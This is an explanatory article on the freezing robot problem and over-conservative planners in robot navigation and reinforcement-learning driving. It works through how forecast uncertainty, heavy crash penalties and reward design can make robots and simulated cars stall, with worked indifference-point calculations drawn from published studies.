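# Heavy collision penalties, over-conservative planners and the freezing robot problem

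## What are crash penalties, over-cautious planners and frozen robots?

The freezing robot problem occurs when the planner, the part of a robot or automated vehicle that chooses its next movements, classifies every forward path as unsafe. The machine then stops or makes needless evasive moves, although people could pass. Training can also cause a standstill. Engineers often train driving software by trial and error, with a numerical penalty for each crash, and under some penalties and some kinds of training the software learns not to move at all. Both failures are forms of over-conservatism, which means giving up progress for no reduction in risk or for one too small to be worth it.

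*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car trying to merge from a slip road into dense traffic moving at around 5 metres per second. Some of the gaps between vehicles are less than 2 metres long, so a 4-metre car cannot enter them unless somebody slows down. Some drivers will do so if the car looks likely to reach the merge point before them. When the car was trained in dense traffic from the start, it learned to stay still in the merge lane, where it avoided every collision but failed to merge.

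A delivery robot may meet a group of people walking towards it shoulder to shoulder. They would make room for it, as they do for each other, but the robot predicts that each of them will keep walking straight ahead, leaving no gap. It therefore stops or takes a wide detour around the whole group. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes tests of a robot in a university dining hall at peak hours. In one run, the robot steered so far out of people's way that it hit a wall. The tracks of the people in the hall show them passing between one another.

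### How a planner works

A typical planner runs in a loop. The robot uses its sensors to estimate where it is, where other people and vehicles are, and how they are moving. It then predicts those movements a short way into the future. The planner compares possible paths and picks one, and a separate control module turns it into steering, acceleration and braking. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) contrasts this modular design with "end-to-end" driving, in which a single learned system turns sensor data directly into driving actions.

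*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives an example of how a planner chooses a path. Each candidate path is a list of ten positions, one for every tenth of a second. The planner adds up penalties for departing from the desired speed, for straying from the desired position across the lanes, and for how the path relates to the predicted path of each other vehicle. It then picks the path with the lowest total that also meets two hard constraints. The car may not leave the roadway, and it may not come close to a point where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same moment. The forecast therefore limits which paths are available, and if the predicted positions of other people fill the space ahead, the constraints rule out every forward path, however low its total.

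The robot follows only the first part of the path, then senses and plans again. Engineers call this receding horizon control. Replanning lets a robot recover from a bad forecast if the next observation corrects it, but helps little if every new forecast repeats the same mistake.

### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

A vehicle may instead rely on a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action and is often a trained neural network. Reinforcement learning produces a policy through repeated trials. At each time step, the learner receives a description of the situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a new state and a number called the reward, which is negative when the outcome is bad. The sum of rewards and penalties over an episode, or one attempt from start to finish, is called the return. Training adjusts the policy to make the return large on average.

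In the slip-road simulation, the state contains each vehicle's distance to the merge point, its speed, its acceleration and a hidden number for how readily its driver gives way. The basic version of the learner observes the positions and speeds of up to four neighbouring cars, but not the hidden number. At each step it can raise or lower its acceleration, brake hard, or release the brake. Its reward is 1 for reaching a point 50 metres beyond the merge and −1 for a collision.

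Designers usually apply a discount, a factor slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step before it arrives. Bouton and colleagues used 0.95 per step, so the bonus for a merge is worth about 0.36 if it arrives after 20 steps and about 0.08 after 50. This favours quick merges but leaves very little reward for a merge after a long wait, while a vehicle that never moves gets exactly zero. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat the discount as an aid to learning and leave it out when they work out which behaviour a reward function favours.

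An episode in which the vehicle only waits needs a time limit to end it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a merge takes roughly 250 steps, at ten decisions a second, if the car starts preparing 300 metres before a 100-metre merging area. The score for an unfinished attempt helps determine how much the vehicle loses by waiting. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which covers simulated turns and merges, an unfinished manoeuvre scores 0 and a collision −50.

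As Knox and colleagues point out, the cost that a planner minimises is a reward with its sign reversed, so a badly weighted crash penalty can produce bad behaviour in either a planner or a reinforcement learning system.

### The sparse collision penalty

A sparse collision penalty is a negative reward given only when a crash happens. Abouelazm and colleagues write it as a reward of *x* if there is a collision and 0 otherwise, where *x* is a negative number the designer sets by hand. They call it the simplest way to put safety into a reward function and cite a dozen works that use it. Collision penalties of various kinds are among the most common reward terms in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which surveys work in the driving simulator CARLA.

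A fixed crash penalty is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. A near miss draws no penalty, so the learner gets no warning before a crash. Some designers therefore scale the penalty with speed or add a dense term, which can apply at every step, such as a penalty that rises as the time to collision falls.

Designers make the penalty large partly because a crash is far worse than a delay, and partly because a small penalty for a rare event barely changes the average return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out the arithmetic for an overtaking manoeuvre. Suppose an attempt without an accident scores between −1 and 1, an accident scores −*r*, and accidents happen with probability *p*. Accidents then lower the average return by *p* × *r*. If *p* × *r* is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can outscore a careful one. To hold accidents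 down to a probability *p*, the designer needs *r* to be much larger than 1/*p*, which means far above a billion for one accident in a billion attempts.

A penalty of that size makes learning very hard. The variance of the return grows roughly as *p* × *r*², so rare crashes outweigh the rest of the training signal. A learner with that accident rate would also need a billion attempts on average to experience a single crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that the reward was the wrong place to guarantee safety and used hard constraints on the path instead.

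Published penalties are far smaller than this but can still dwarf everything else in the reward. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets the penalty for a crash at speed *v* at 1000 × (*v*² + 0.5). At the vehicle's top speed of 6 metres per second, the penalty is 36,500, compared with 4 for each time step spent standing still. Ignoring discounting, a one per cent chance of a full-speed crash carries the same expected penalty as about 91 steps of standing still. The indifference point is the crash probability at which acting and staying put have equal expected reward.

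The effect of a crash penalty depends on its size relative to the other reward terms. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns that too small a weight on the desired speed yields a vehicle that crawls or does not move. A stationary vehicle does not prove that the crash penalty was heavy. On the slip road, the penalty for a crash was no larger than the bonus for success. Abouelazm and colleagues, drawing on Knox and colleagues, describe the opposite error, in which a vehicle behind a static obstacle may do better by driving into it because the penalties for lack of progress eventually add up to more than the crash penalty. That behaviour gives a designer good reason to raise the crash penalty.

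### Waiting, freezing and learned timidity

Three different conditions can hold a vehicle at the end of a slip road, and a passer-by could not tell them apart.

Justified waiting is the right decision in the circumstances. If every driver on the main road ignores a merging car and no gap is long enough, the car should wait until a long enough gap appears. Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes choose not to drive at all when the chance of a collision is too high, for instance in severe weather. A machine that never waited would be dangerous, so any fix for over-conservatism has to preserve justified waiting.

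In the freezing robot problem, a robot freezes because its planner doesn't predict that people will adjust to it, so it misses a safe way through that their adjustment would create. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) illustrates this with a doorway wide enough for two. The robot predicts that an oncoming pedestrian will walk straight through without giving any room, so it dodges, although the person would probably have left space. The planner may be weighing safety against progress sensibly, but its prediction of what the pedestrian will do is wrong.

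Learned timidity comes from the reward or the training, and it can appear in a policy that makes no explicit forecast. Sometimes standing still has the highest average return under the reward the designer chose, so even a perfect learner would stand still. In other cases, a better policy exists under the same reward, but the learner never finds it during training. The slip-road vehicle is an example of this second problem, since Bouton and colleagues obtained a policy that merged by starting the training in lighter traffic, without changing the reward. A heavy collision penalty makes this kind of training failure more likely. Knox and colleagues describe the worry that a learner will correctly discover that its current driving is too unsafe to be worth attempting, and will stop moving before it can improve. They think a good starting policy, or carefully designed extra rewards during training,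 can overcome this.

The distinction matters because these problems need different fixes. A better model of how people react should get a frozen planner moving, but it may not help a policy whose reward favours standing still. Lowering the crash penalty might get that policy moving, but a planner that forbids every predicted overlap may have no penalty to lower. If the car was right to wait, either change could make its driving worse. The problems can also occur together, because a system can have both a poor forecast and a heavy penalty.

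A robot can freeze without stopping completely. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a method for steering robots around pedestrians, lists both oscillation and a complete halt as results of freezing. Sun and colleagues extend the idea to an automated vehicle that creeps across an intersection. They also argue that problems start well before a crowd is packed. They cite one study in which robots came to a standstill only at about 0.55 people per square metre, and another that found a threefold drop in performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55.

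Excessive caution is a fault in its own right. A robot that does not arrive has failed at its task, and a vehicle that holds back on a shared road delays everyone behind it. Sun and colleagues mention that overcaution can slow traffic and disrupt the natural rhythm of a walking crowd. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask that a driving policy not be so defensive that it upsets the normal flow of traffic. Caution can also create danger. A driver who expects the car ahead to go may run into it when it stops for no visible reason, and a sudden evasive move can cause a collision, as it did in the dining hall.

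### How two fields came to describe the same symptom

Robots began to move among the public in the late 1990s, when RHINO guided visitors around a museum in Bonn and its successor MINERVA did the same at the Smithsonian. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), nearly every system studied before 2010 first predicted where people would go and then acted, as though the robot's own movement had no effect on them. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) defined the resulting failure, known as the freezing robot problem. By 2018, *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* described robot freezing as a widely studied problem.

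Researchers on learned driving started instead with the reward, and had difficulty making a vehicle safe without making it useless. In dense traffic they met the same problem as the crowd roboticists, because a car that needs a gap depends on other drivers much as a robot in a corridor depends on pedestrians. In 2019 Bouton and colleagues used the term "freezing robot problem" for deadlock at a merge. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied it to lane changes and observed that staying stationary might be a car's only feasible way to avoid a collision. The concern persists in *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), whose reward combines only progress and collisions, partly because the two conflict so sharply, since a planner may avoid crashes by moving very slowly.

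Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) consider both explanations in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, a study of robots in crowds. They warn that large collision penalties can encourage learned policies to freeze. They also tested ORCA, a geometric method that chooses velocities assuming that everyone shares responsibility for avoiding collisions. ORCA remained largely safe in dense simulated crowds but often froze, because it tends to find no velocity it can accept as collision-free when people stand close together.

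## Why does a robot freeze in a crowd even when it predicts each person well?

Trautman argues that a robot with perfect forecasts of every person would still freeze in a dense enough crowd, because those forecasts leave out the room that people make for someone walking towards them. He and Krause proposed this explanation in 2010, and he developed it in his thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Until then, nearly everyone trying to prevent freezing had tried to improve the forecasts. They reasoned that a robot unsure of where people are going has to avoid every place they might be, and soon has nowhere left to go. Trautman agrees that this also happens.

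### How forecast error fills a corridor

Many trackers use the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's position from noisy sensor readings. A simple version assumes that a pedestrian keeps walking at the same velocity, apart from small random changes. The filter keeps an estimate of the person's position and velocity, and a covariance, which measures how far off that estimate is likely to be. Each new sighting shrinks the covariance, but a forecast has no new sightings, so the covariance grows with every step into the future. If Σ is the covariance now, the covariance one step ahead is *A*Σ*A*ᵀ + *FWF*ᵀ. The matrix *A* moves the person forward by one time step, which turns any error in velocity into a further error in position. *W* gives the size of the random changes, and *F* determines which quantities they affect.

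Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are 6 metres apart in a corridor 4 metres wide, each moving towards the other at 1 metre per second, so that they will meet after 3 seconds. The standard deviation of the pedestrian's forecast position across the corridor grows by 0.3 metres each second, roughly what happens if the tracker knows the person's sideways speed only to within 0.3 metres per second. A band reaching two standard deviations to either side of the forecast should contain the person about 95 per cent of the time. It is 1.2 metres wide after one second, 2.4 after two and 3.6 after three. If the person is walking down the middle, the band then leaves only 20 centimetres along each wall. A robot half a metre wide cannot fit through either gap, although the person's body will take up only about half a metre and leave about 1.75 metres free on each side.

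More people make this much worse. If two people walk side by side, each a metre from the nearer wall, their bands grow to cover the whole corridor in under two seconds. Each band reasonably describes where one person might be, but the planner has to avoid all of them at once. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* describes this as the union of the predictions blocking every move the robot could make.

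Du Toit and Burdick produced the same effect in simulation in *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments* (2010). Their robot was a disc 1 metre across with a goal 10 metres straight ahead. Two discs of the same size came towards it, one 2 metres to the left of its direct path and the other 2 metres to the right, leaving a 3-metre gap between them. A rule called a chance constraint limited the acceptable probability of colliding with either disc to one per cent at each step. With ordinary forecasts, the planner could not find an acceptable path through the gap, even though it was three times the robot's width, and planned a route around both discs.

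### Why holding the error down helps only in sparse crowds

Du Toit and Burdick's remedy takes into account that the robot will keep observing people as it moves. A robot that replans at every step never has to rely on a three-second forecast to get through a gap, because it will have newer observations by the time it arrives. They credit Yan and Bitmead with an earlier, cruder version, which fixes the forecast error for the whole plan at its value one step ahead.

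Their own method predicts how much each future sighting will reduce the error. When motion is linear and errors follow a normal distribution, the planner can calculate in advance how much a sighting will narrow the spread of the estimate, because the narrowing does not depend on the sensor reading. The sighting will also move the centre of the estimate by an unpredictable amount, so the planner leaves the centre where it is, which assumes that the most likely reading will arrive.

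With this change, the simulated robot went between the two discs. Du Toit and Burdick then ran 200 simulations in which two discs crossed the robot's path from either side. The new planner found a shorter route than the ordinary one in 72 per cent of them, and a route at least a fifth shorter in 17.5 per cent. The benefit was smaller in a test with a single fixed obstacle. The ordinary planner's plan was so cautious that it stopped short of the goal, but replanning corrected it along the way, so the robot followed much the same route under either method. Du Toit and Burdick kept the approach in a later article, *Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*.

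None of the simulated discs reacted to the robot, and none needed to, because the gap was already wide enough and only the forecast error made it seem too narrow. Trautman grants that holding the error constant works well when a crowd is sparse enough for such gaps to exist. More detailed models of how individuals walk have the same effect, for example by using a person's likely destination to narrow the forecast along the whole route. These improvements can shrink each band no further than the width of a human body.

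### Perfect forecasts and people walking side by side

Suppose four people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side and evenly spaced down the same 4-metre corridor, and this time the robot knows exactly where each of them will be at every moment. Their bodies take up 2 metres, which leaves 2 metres free, four times the robot's width. But that space is split into five gaps of 40 centimetres, and the robot needs 50, so it can't get through even with a perfect forecast. If the two people in the middle each moved 20 centimetres outwards, the central gap would widen to 80 centimetres and the robot could pass.

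People do make room for each other. Trautman shows recorded tracks of a group walking shoulder to shoulder towards a single pedestrian. Before the group notices the pedestrian, their projected paths form an unbroken row. A little later, everyone in the group has shifted to open a gap.

He also tested a planner that ignores this behaviour, using video shot from above a doorway at the university ETH Zurich. The planner received the start and end points of people who had walked through an oncoming crowd. It treated everyone else's most likely path as certain, so a wide spread in the forecasts could not have caused any detours. Over ten scenes, its routes averaged about 403 pixels, between 6 and 7 per cent longer than the 378 averaged by the people who made the crossing. In the worst scene the difference was 13 per cent. These detours are modest, but the test was easy because the crowd in the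 video had already parted for a person, and the planner could use openings that its own evasive route might never have produced.

To state the argument mathematically, let *f* be the robot's path and let *c* be its cost, which is the path's length plus penalties for colliding with anyone. An ordinary planner chooses the *f* with the lowest average cost over all the futures its forecasts allow. With perfect forecasts there is only one future, so the cost becomes *c*(*f*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ), where *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the known paths of the *n* people. In this model, the robot can change *f* but none of the *z*s. As *n* rises in a fixed area, the people's paths take up more of the floor, and the robot's lowest-cost path has to become longer or run into somebody. Trautman concludes that the lowest achievable cost rises without limit as the crowd grows, and he calls this unlimited rise the "freezing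 robot problem".

A planner that must choose one path to suit many possible futures cannot do better, on average, than one that knows which future will occur. So if a robot freezes even with perfect foresight, better forecasts of individuals cannot fully solve the problem.

This reasoning is closer to a sketch than a full proof. The total penalty grows without limit only if penalties keep adding up as more people get in the way. Even then, the robot stops only if the planner scores standing still better than moving.

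The forecasts are "perfect" only in the sense that they describe exactly what people will do if the robot has no influence on them. In a real corridor, the group may part if the robot comes forward and walk straight on if it swerves. If so, a robot that always swerves will make its own forecasts come true. An engineer who compared those forecasts with the recorded tracks could find them accurate and never learn that the robot had missed a way through.

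### The exact claim and its assumptions

Trautman claims that a planner will freeze or take needless evasive action in a dense enough crowd if it forecasts people's movements without accounting for how its own movements affect them. More accurate forecasts can raise the density at which this happens but cannot remove the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* repeats the argument, including for the case of perfect prediction.

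The claim holds only when people are spread across the space. If a large crowd lines the walls and leaves the middle of a room empty, a robot whose planner ignores cooperation can drive straight through, as Trautman observed. A small group walking side by side can also make a robot freeze in a nearly empty hall. Density is therefore only a rough guide to whether a robot will freeze.

A robot can sometimes avoid freezing by following somebody. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) still name freezing as a key difficulty in dense crowds. Their robot joins a group of pedestrians heading in a suitable direction, and they report that it freezes less often. The floor just behind a walking person is usually clear, so this could work even if nobody makes room for the robot, but it requires a group going the right way.

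The claim also assumes that the planner refuses any path with a high predicted risk of collision. A planner that tolerates more risk can keep moving. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a policy for a service robot that rarely froze, running out of time in fewer than 0.5 per cent of simulated episodes at every crowd size tested. However, its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5 per cent with five people in the room to 17.4 per cent with ten, which few building managers would accept.

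Freezing counts as a failure only if people would have let the robot through. Trautman's best evidence that they would have comes from his trial in the Caltech dining hall, where people steering the same robot by remote control completed 85 crossings. Passable routes therefore existed, although the drivers found crossing extremely difficult above 0.8 people per square metre.

The argument includes no threshold density for freezing, which depends on the width of the robot, the layout of the space and how people arrange themselves. The method in *Frozone* identifies pedestrians who are likely to box the robot in and steers away from them early. It aims to reduce freezing at densities of up to 1 person per square metre without relying on anyone to cooperate. According to the paper, freezing is still hard to avoid completely beyond a certain density unless people help, which fits Trautman's claim.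 Published results are hard to compare because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities.

### Planners that react to the present moment

If long forecasts cause trouble, a designer might try to do without them. The dynamic window approach, which steered the museum guide RHINO, chooses a velocity only for the next moment. The window is the set of combinations of speed and turning rate that the motors can reach in a short interval. *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) explains that the planner keeps only the velocities from which the robot could still stop safely. It scores each on progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle on that course, then picks the best. *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*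 (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1997) reports that RHINO moved safely among people at up to 95 centimetres per second.

The stopping rule makes this method slow down in a crowd. A robot that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs about 90 centimetres to stop from RHINO's top speed, but only 4 centimetres to stop from 20 centimetres per second. When people stand close on every side, the rule allows only very low speeds. The method also measures the distance to obstacles in what Malmir and colleagues call a static snapshot of the surroundings, so it treats a gap as closed even if a person will step aside and open it half a second later.

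Trautman built a simplified planner on the same principle for the dining hall. Ten times a second, it forecast people's movements half a second ahead, about the time the robot needed to stop from its top speed of 0.3 metres per second. It then checked speeds from zero up in steps of 0.05 metres per second and chose the fastest with an estimated collision probability below 0.3. At the growth rate in the corridor example, the error band after half a second is only 60 centimetres wide, so runaway uncertainty probably doesn't explain what happened next.

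In heavy crowds the robot hardly moved until people left, and it completed no run with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. That figure has become a common reference point, but it comes from a planner that could change only the robot's speed, whereas the true dynamic window approach can also change its direction. The average also includes the time the robot waited for the crowd to thin out, so the density at the start of a run could be considerably higher.

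By standing still, the robot may also have made people less likely to make room for it, since they may not have realised that it was trying to pass. Trautman observes that a passer-by cannot tell whether a completely stationary robot is switched off or waiting for them to move.

### ORCA and the fixed half-share

Under optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), the robot relies on other people to help avoid collisions. For each neighbour, it calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time. It makes half of that change and leaves the other half to the neighbour. If the two need to move apart sideways at an extra 0.4 metres per second, the robot contributes 0.2 and leaves the rest to the person. On a plot of the robot's possible velocities, each neighbour therefore rules out everything on one side of a straight line. From the remaining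 velocities, the robot picks the one closest to the velocity it would have chosen in an empty room.

ORCA works well when every machine follows the same rule. Pedestrians do not reliably do their half of the avoiding, and Malmir and colleagues note that ORCA then fails. If the person in the example keeps walking straight, the robot has made only half of the necessary change and must make the rest later, with less time left.

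In a dense crowd, the restrictions can also conflict. People on the left and right rule out velocities to either side, somebody approaching from the front may rule out going forward, and somebody walking up from behind rules out standing still. The set of permitted velocities is then empty. ORCA allows for other people's help, so Trautman's proof does not cover this case. ORCA fails here because it assigns everyone a fixed share of the collision avoidance and requires the robot to be safe from every neighbour at once.

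Trautman tried extensively to run a forerunner of ORCA, called reciprocal velocity obstacles, in the dining hall. When all the robots use this method, they do not collide or sway back and forth in front of each other. Among people, it was unsafe even with a single pedestrian, and at times the robot did not seem to respond to someone walking directly at it. Trautman attributes this partly to noise in the tracking data, which smoothing did not fix, and partly to people not choosing their velocities by a set rule. He left the method out of his measured trials.

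In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) state that the thesis investigated a long list of earlier methods, including reciprocal velocity obstacles, by theory and experiment and found that they suffer from freezing. However, the relevant part of the thesis is titled "Description of Untested Navigation Algorithms". In it, Trautman argues that the two simpler planners he did test capture the essential features of most of the others. This argument is reasonable for methods that forecast each person separately, since the proof applies to them directly. It is much weaker for reciprocal methods, which failed in the dining hall for other reasons. Trautman and Patel also cite other groups that reproduced the freezing robot problem, so the evidence is not limited to one dining hall.

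### When the detour is worse than stopping

A planner that rejects every path through a crowd may send the robot around the edge instead of halting, if there is space there and its cost function rewards getting closer to the goal. In the dining hall, Trautman also tested a planner that forecast each person separately and looked further ahead than the stop-and-go version. It often sent the robot creeping along the walled edge of the test area. The robot could not steer precisely enough to stay clear of the walls, so many of these runs were unsafe.

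Trautman therefore calls highly evasive paths dangerous, not just inefficient, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* takes the same view. His thesis does not directly compare the danger of a detour with the danger of stopping, but the safety procedure gives some indication. Trautman followed the robot on foot and triggered an emergency stop if it came within a metre of a wall or a person and nothing suggested that they would avoid a collision. The robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so it stopped almost at once. He thus used stopping to deal with detours that had gone wrong. This supports the view that halting is safer than a bad detour for a slow robot among pedestrians, but a vehicle in fast traffic cannot rely on this.

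Detours also work badly as a general rule for moving through crowds. Trautman asks readers to imagine a room where everyone plans this way and tries to squeeze along the wall.

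## When does a crash penalty make standing still the best choice?

A learned policy can also stand still because its reward function makes that the best choice, whatever the people around it would do. The crash penalty needed for this depends on how often the policy crashes and how much reward it gets for standing still.

### The break-even crash probability

Suppose a vehicle has a single decision to make: attempt a manoeuvre or stay where it is. A successful attempt returns *S*, staying put returns *I*, and an attempt that ends in a crash returns −*C*. If attempts crash with probability *p*, acting has an average return of (1 − *p*)*S* − *pC*, which equals *S* − *p*(*S* + *C*). This is greater than *I* only when

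*p* < (*S* − *I*)/(*S* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the indifference point. Its numerator is the return from succeeding minus the return from staying put, and its denominator is the return from succeeding minus the return from crashing. Each return covers a whole episode, so it includes any rewards the vehicle collects on the way.

In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic. A completed turn scores 50 × exp(−steps/50) + 10, where each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a 50-step turn scores about 28.4. An unfinished turn scores 0 and a crash scores −50. Turning and standing still therefore have the same expected score when the probability of a crash is 28.4/78.4, or about 36 per cent. A car that crashed in a third of its turns would still score better than one that never turned. If the crash penalty rises to 1,000,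 the break-even probability falls to 28.4/1,028.4, or about 2.8 per cent. With that penalty, it is 1.1 per cent for a 200-step turn, which scores only 10.9.

The researchers tried penalties of this size. They first raised the penalty to values such as 1,000, hoping to make their policies safer, but the resulting policies were overly conservative and often did not attempt the manoeuvres. The paper gives no numbers for this, so readers cannot tell how often the car failed to attempt a manoeuvre or at what penalty this began. The evidence is anecdotal but useful, and the result led the researchers to switch to a method that trains on the worst outcomes.

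The formula makes the anecdote plausible. The paper reports how often several standard learning algorithms crashed after training with the penalty of 50. PPO crashed in 4 of 100 left turns. With a penalty of 1,000, the same driving would average 0.96 × 28.4 − 0.04 × 1,000, or about −13, so standing still would be better. Two other algorithms each crashed in 2 of 100 turns and would average about 8, which makes turning worthwhile. A fourth had no crashes, although 100 clean trials are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3 per cent. A heavier penalty might have taught all of them to drive more carefully. But an algorithm that has just started training crashes much more often than any of these, so standing still is the better choice at that stage.

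### The score for staying put

A high *I* can make a policy just as timid as a high *C* can, though designers trying to fix a timid policy tend to look at *C*. If a successful drive yields the same reward as staying put, *S* − *I* is zero and no crash risk is acceptable, however small the penalty. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a case close to this. A collision penalty taught the policy to avoid crashes but did not encourage speed, and the vehicle became too conservative. The remedy was a separate reward for driving fast.

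Sometimes standing still has a value of its own. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses a game in which a vehicle and a pedestrian cross the same intersection. Each player starts with 50 points, and whoever crosses first gets 50 more. A collision replaces the whole score with −100 for the vehicle or −150 for the pedestrian. Going first without a collision leaves a player with 100 points and yielding leaves 50, so the vehicle should accept a crash risk of up to 50/200, or 25 per cent, and the pedestrian up to 20 per cent. The game also deducts about 17 points for each second spent speeding up or slowing down. If yielding takes one second of braking, it leaves the vehicle with only 33 points, and the crash risk it should accept rises to 33 per cent.

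A bonus meant to encourage safe driving can instead encourage standing still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists rewards that give a small amount for every time step without a collision. Suppose the left-turn reward included a bonus of 0.1 per step. A car that turned in 50 steps would collect 5 extra points, while a car that sat still until the time limit of 300 steps would never crash and would collect 30. With the penalty still at 50, the indifference point would drop from 36 per cent to about 4 per cent.

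Trained policies do learn to collect reward by standing still. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, examined the reward of Roach, a popular learned planner for the CARLA simulator. Part of that reward is for matching an ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Red lights in CARLA last much longer than green ones, so the policy sometimes learned to wait through the green and collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down when approaching a green light. Because this behaviour came from the speed reward, a lighter crash penalty would not have fixed it.

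### Waiting for a better gap

A car at a junction can usually let a bad gap pass and wait for the next one, an option the one-shot formula leaves out. Suppose gaps arrive one after another and the car can judge the crash risk of each, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *m*. Each gap the car waits for, including the first, reduces its return by *c*. With *K* = *S* + *C*, taking a gap with risk *r* has an average return of *S* − *rK*.

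The best rule is to take any gap whose risk is below some threshold *t*. For a gap with a risk of exactly *t*, going and waiting must be equally good. Waiting costs *c*, but the next gap may be safer. It falls below the threshold with probability *t*/*m*, and when it does, its risk is on average *t*/2 lower, which is worth *Kt*/2. The expected benefit of waiting for one more gap is therefore *Kt*²/(2*m*). Setting this equal to *c* gives

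*t* = √(2*mc*/*K*).

Let *m* be 0.1, so that the worst gaps carry a 10 per cent risk, and let *c* be 0.1. With *K* at 100, the threshold is about 1.4 per cent. About one gap in seven is below that, so the car waits for about 7 gaps on average. With *K* at 10,000, the threshold is 0.14 per cent and the average wait is about 71 gaps. Making *K* a hundred times larger therefore makes the wait ten times as long and cuts the average crash risk of the gaps the car takes from 0.7 to 0.07 per cent. This is over-conservative only if the penalty is too large for how bad a crash is compared with a delay.

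So far the car always goes eventually. Suppose success now earns a reward of *S* = 30, and the car can give up at any time for a return of 0. Waiting for an acceptable gap has an average return of *S* − √(2*mcK*), which turns negative once *K* exceeds *S*²/(2*mc*), or 45,000 in this example. Just below that value, the car waits for about 150 gaps and then goes, but just above it, the car never starts. An engineer who raised the penalty step by step would see the waits get longer and then the attempts suddenly stop.

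The calculation assumes independent gaps and no discounting. In real traffic, one short gap tends to follow another, so a driver who has seen ten bad gaps should expect the eleventh to be bad too. The left-turn reward also doesn't penalize every step of waiting equally. Its bonus for a quick turn shrinks more slowly over time, so waiting one more step lowers the reward by about 1 point at the start but only 0.05 after 150 steps. A car that has waited a long time therefore loses little by waiting longer, at least until the time limit approaches.

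With a time limit, the car may refuse to turn even when *K* is well below 45,000. Suppose only ten gaps arrive before time runs out and an unfinished turn scores 0. Even at the tenth gap, the car should not accept a risk above *S*/*K*. With *K* at 10,000, that limit is 0.3 per cent. Only 3 gaps in 100 are that safe, so the car turns in at most 26 per cent of episodes. With *K* at 100, the limit is 30 per cent. Every gap is safer than that, so the car always turns by the tenth. Someone watching the car with *K* at 10,000 would probably describe it much as the 2019 researchers described theirs.

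The most generous assumption is that a nearly risk-free gap will eventually appear. On a crowded slip road, every gap may be too short unless another driver slows down. If the risks run from 1 to 10 per cent instead of from 0 to 10, the car never merges once *K* exceeds about 2,350, rather than 45,000. Waiting longer cannot bring the risk below 1 per cent, and a heavy penalty multiplies that remaining risk. A car that could tell which drivers were going to slow down would face a lower minimum risk and might then merge under the same penalty.

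### An audit of published rewards

Most reward functions from the same period had the opposite problem. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in detail. For 9 of those 10, they could calculate the total reward, ignoring discounting, in three scenarios: the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked.

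Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to the drive that ended in a crash than to staying parked. Their indifference point was therefore above 100 per cent, meaning that setting off was the better choice even if a crash halfway was certain. This was usually because the reward for progress was far larger than the penalty. The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives 1 point per metre, while a crash that wrecks the car deducts only 0.00002 points for damage and 2 for leaving the lane. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway scores about 501 and staying parked scores 0.

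A penalty for standing still can make crashing score higher than staying parked. One reward design from 2020 subtracted 50 points for a collision or for running out of time, and it also penalized every departure from the desired speed. Knox and colleagues calculated that a parked car would score about −3,711, while a car that crashed halfway would score about 175.

Two reward functions ranked the drives correctly. The first, from a 2018 study of intersections where the driver's view may be blocked, gives 1 for success, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A turn completed in 4 seconds scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and sitting still until the 20-second limit scores −1. The indifference point is 1.8/10.9, or 16.5 per cent. When the view was blocked, the limit was 60 seconds. If a successful turn still took 4 seconds, sitting still would score −3 and the indifference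 point would rise to 35 per cent. A designer could therefore double the tolerated risk by extending the time limit, without changing the crash penalty.

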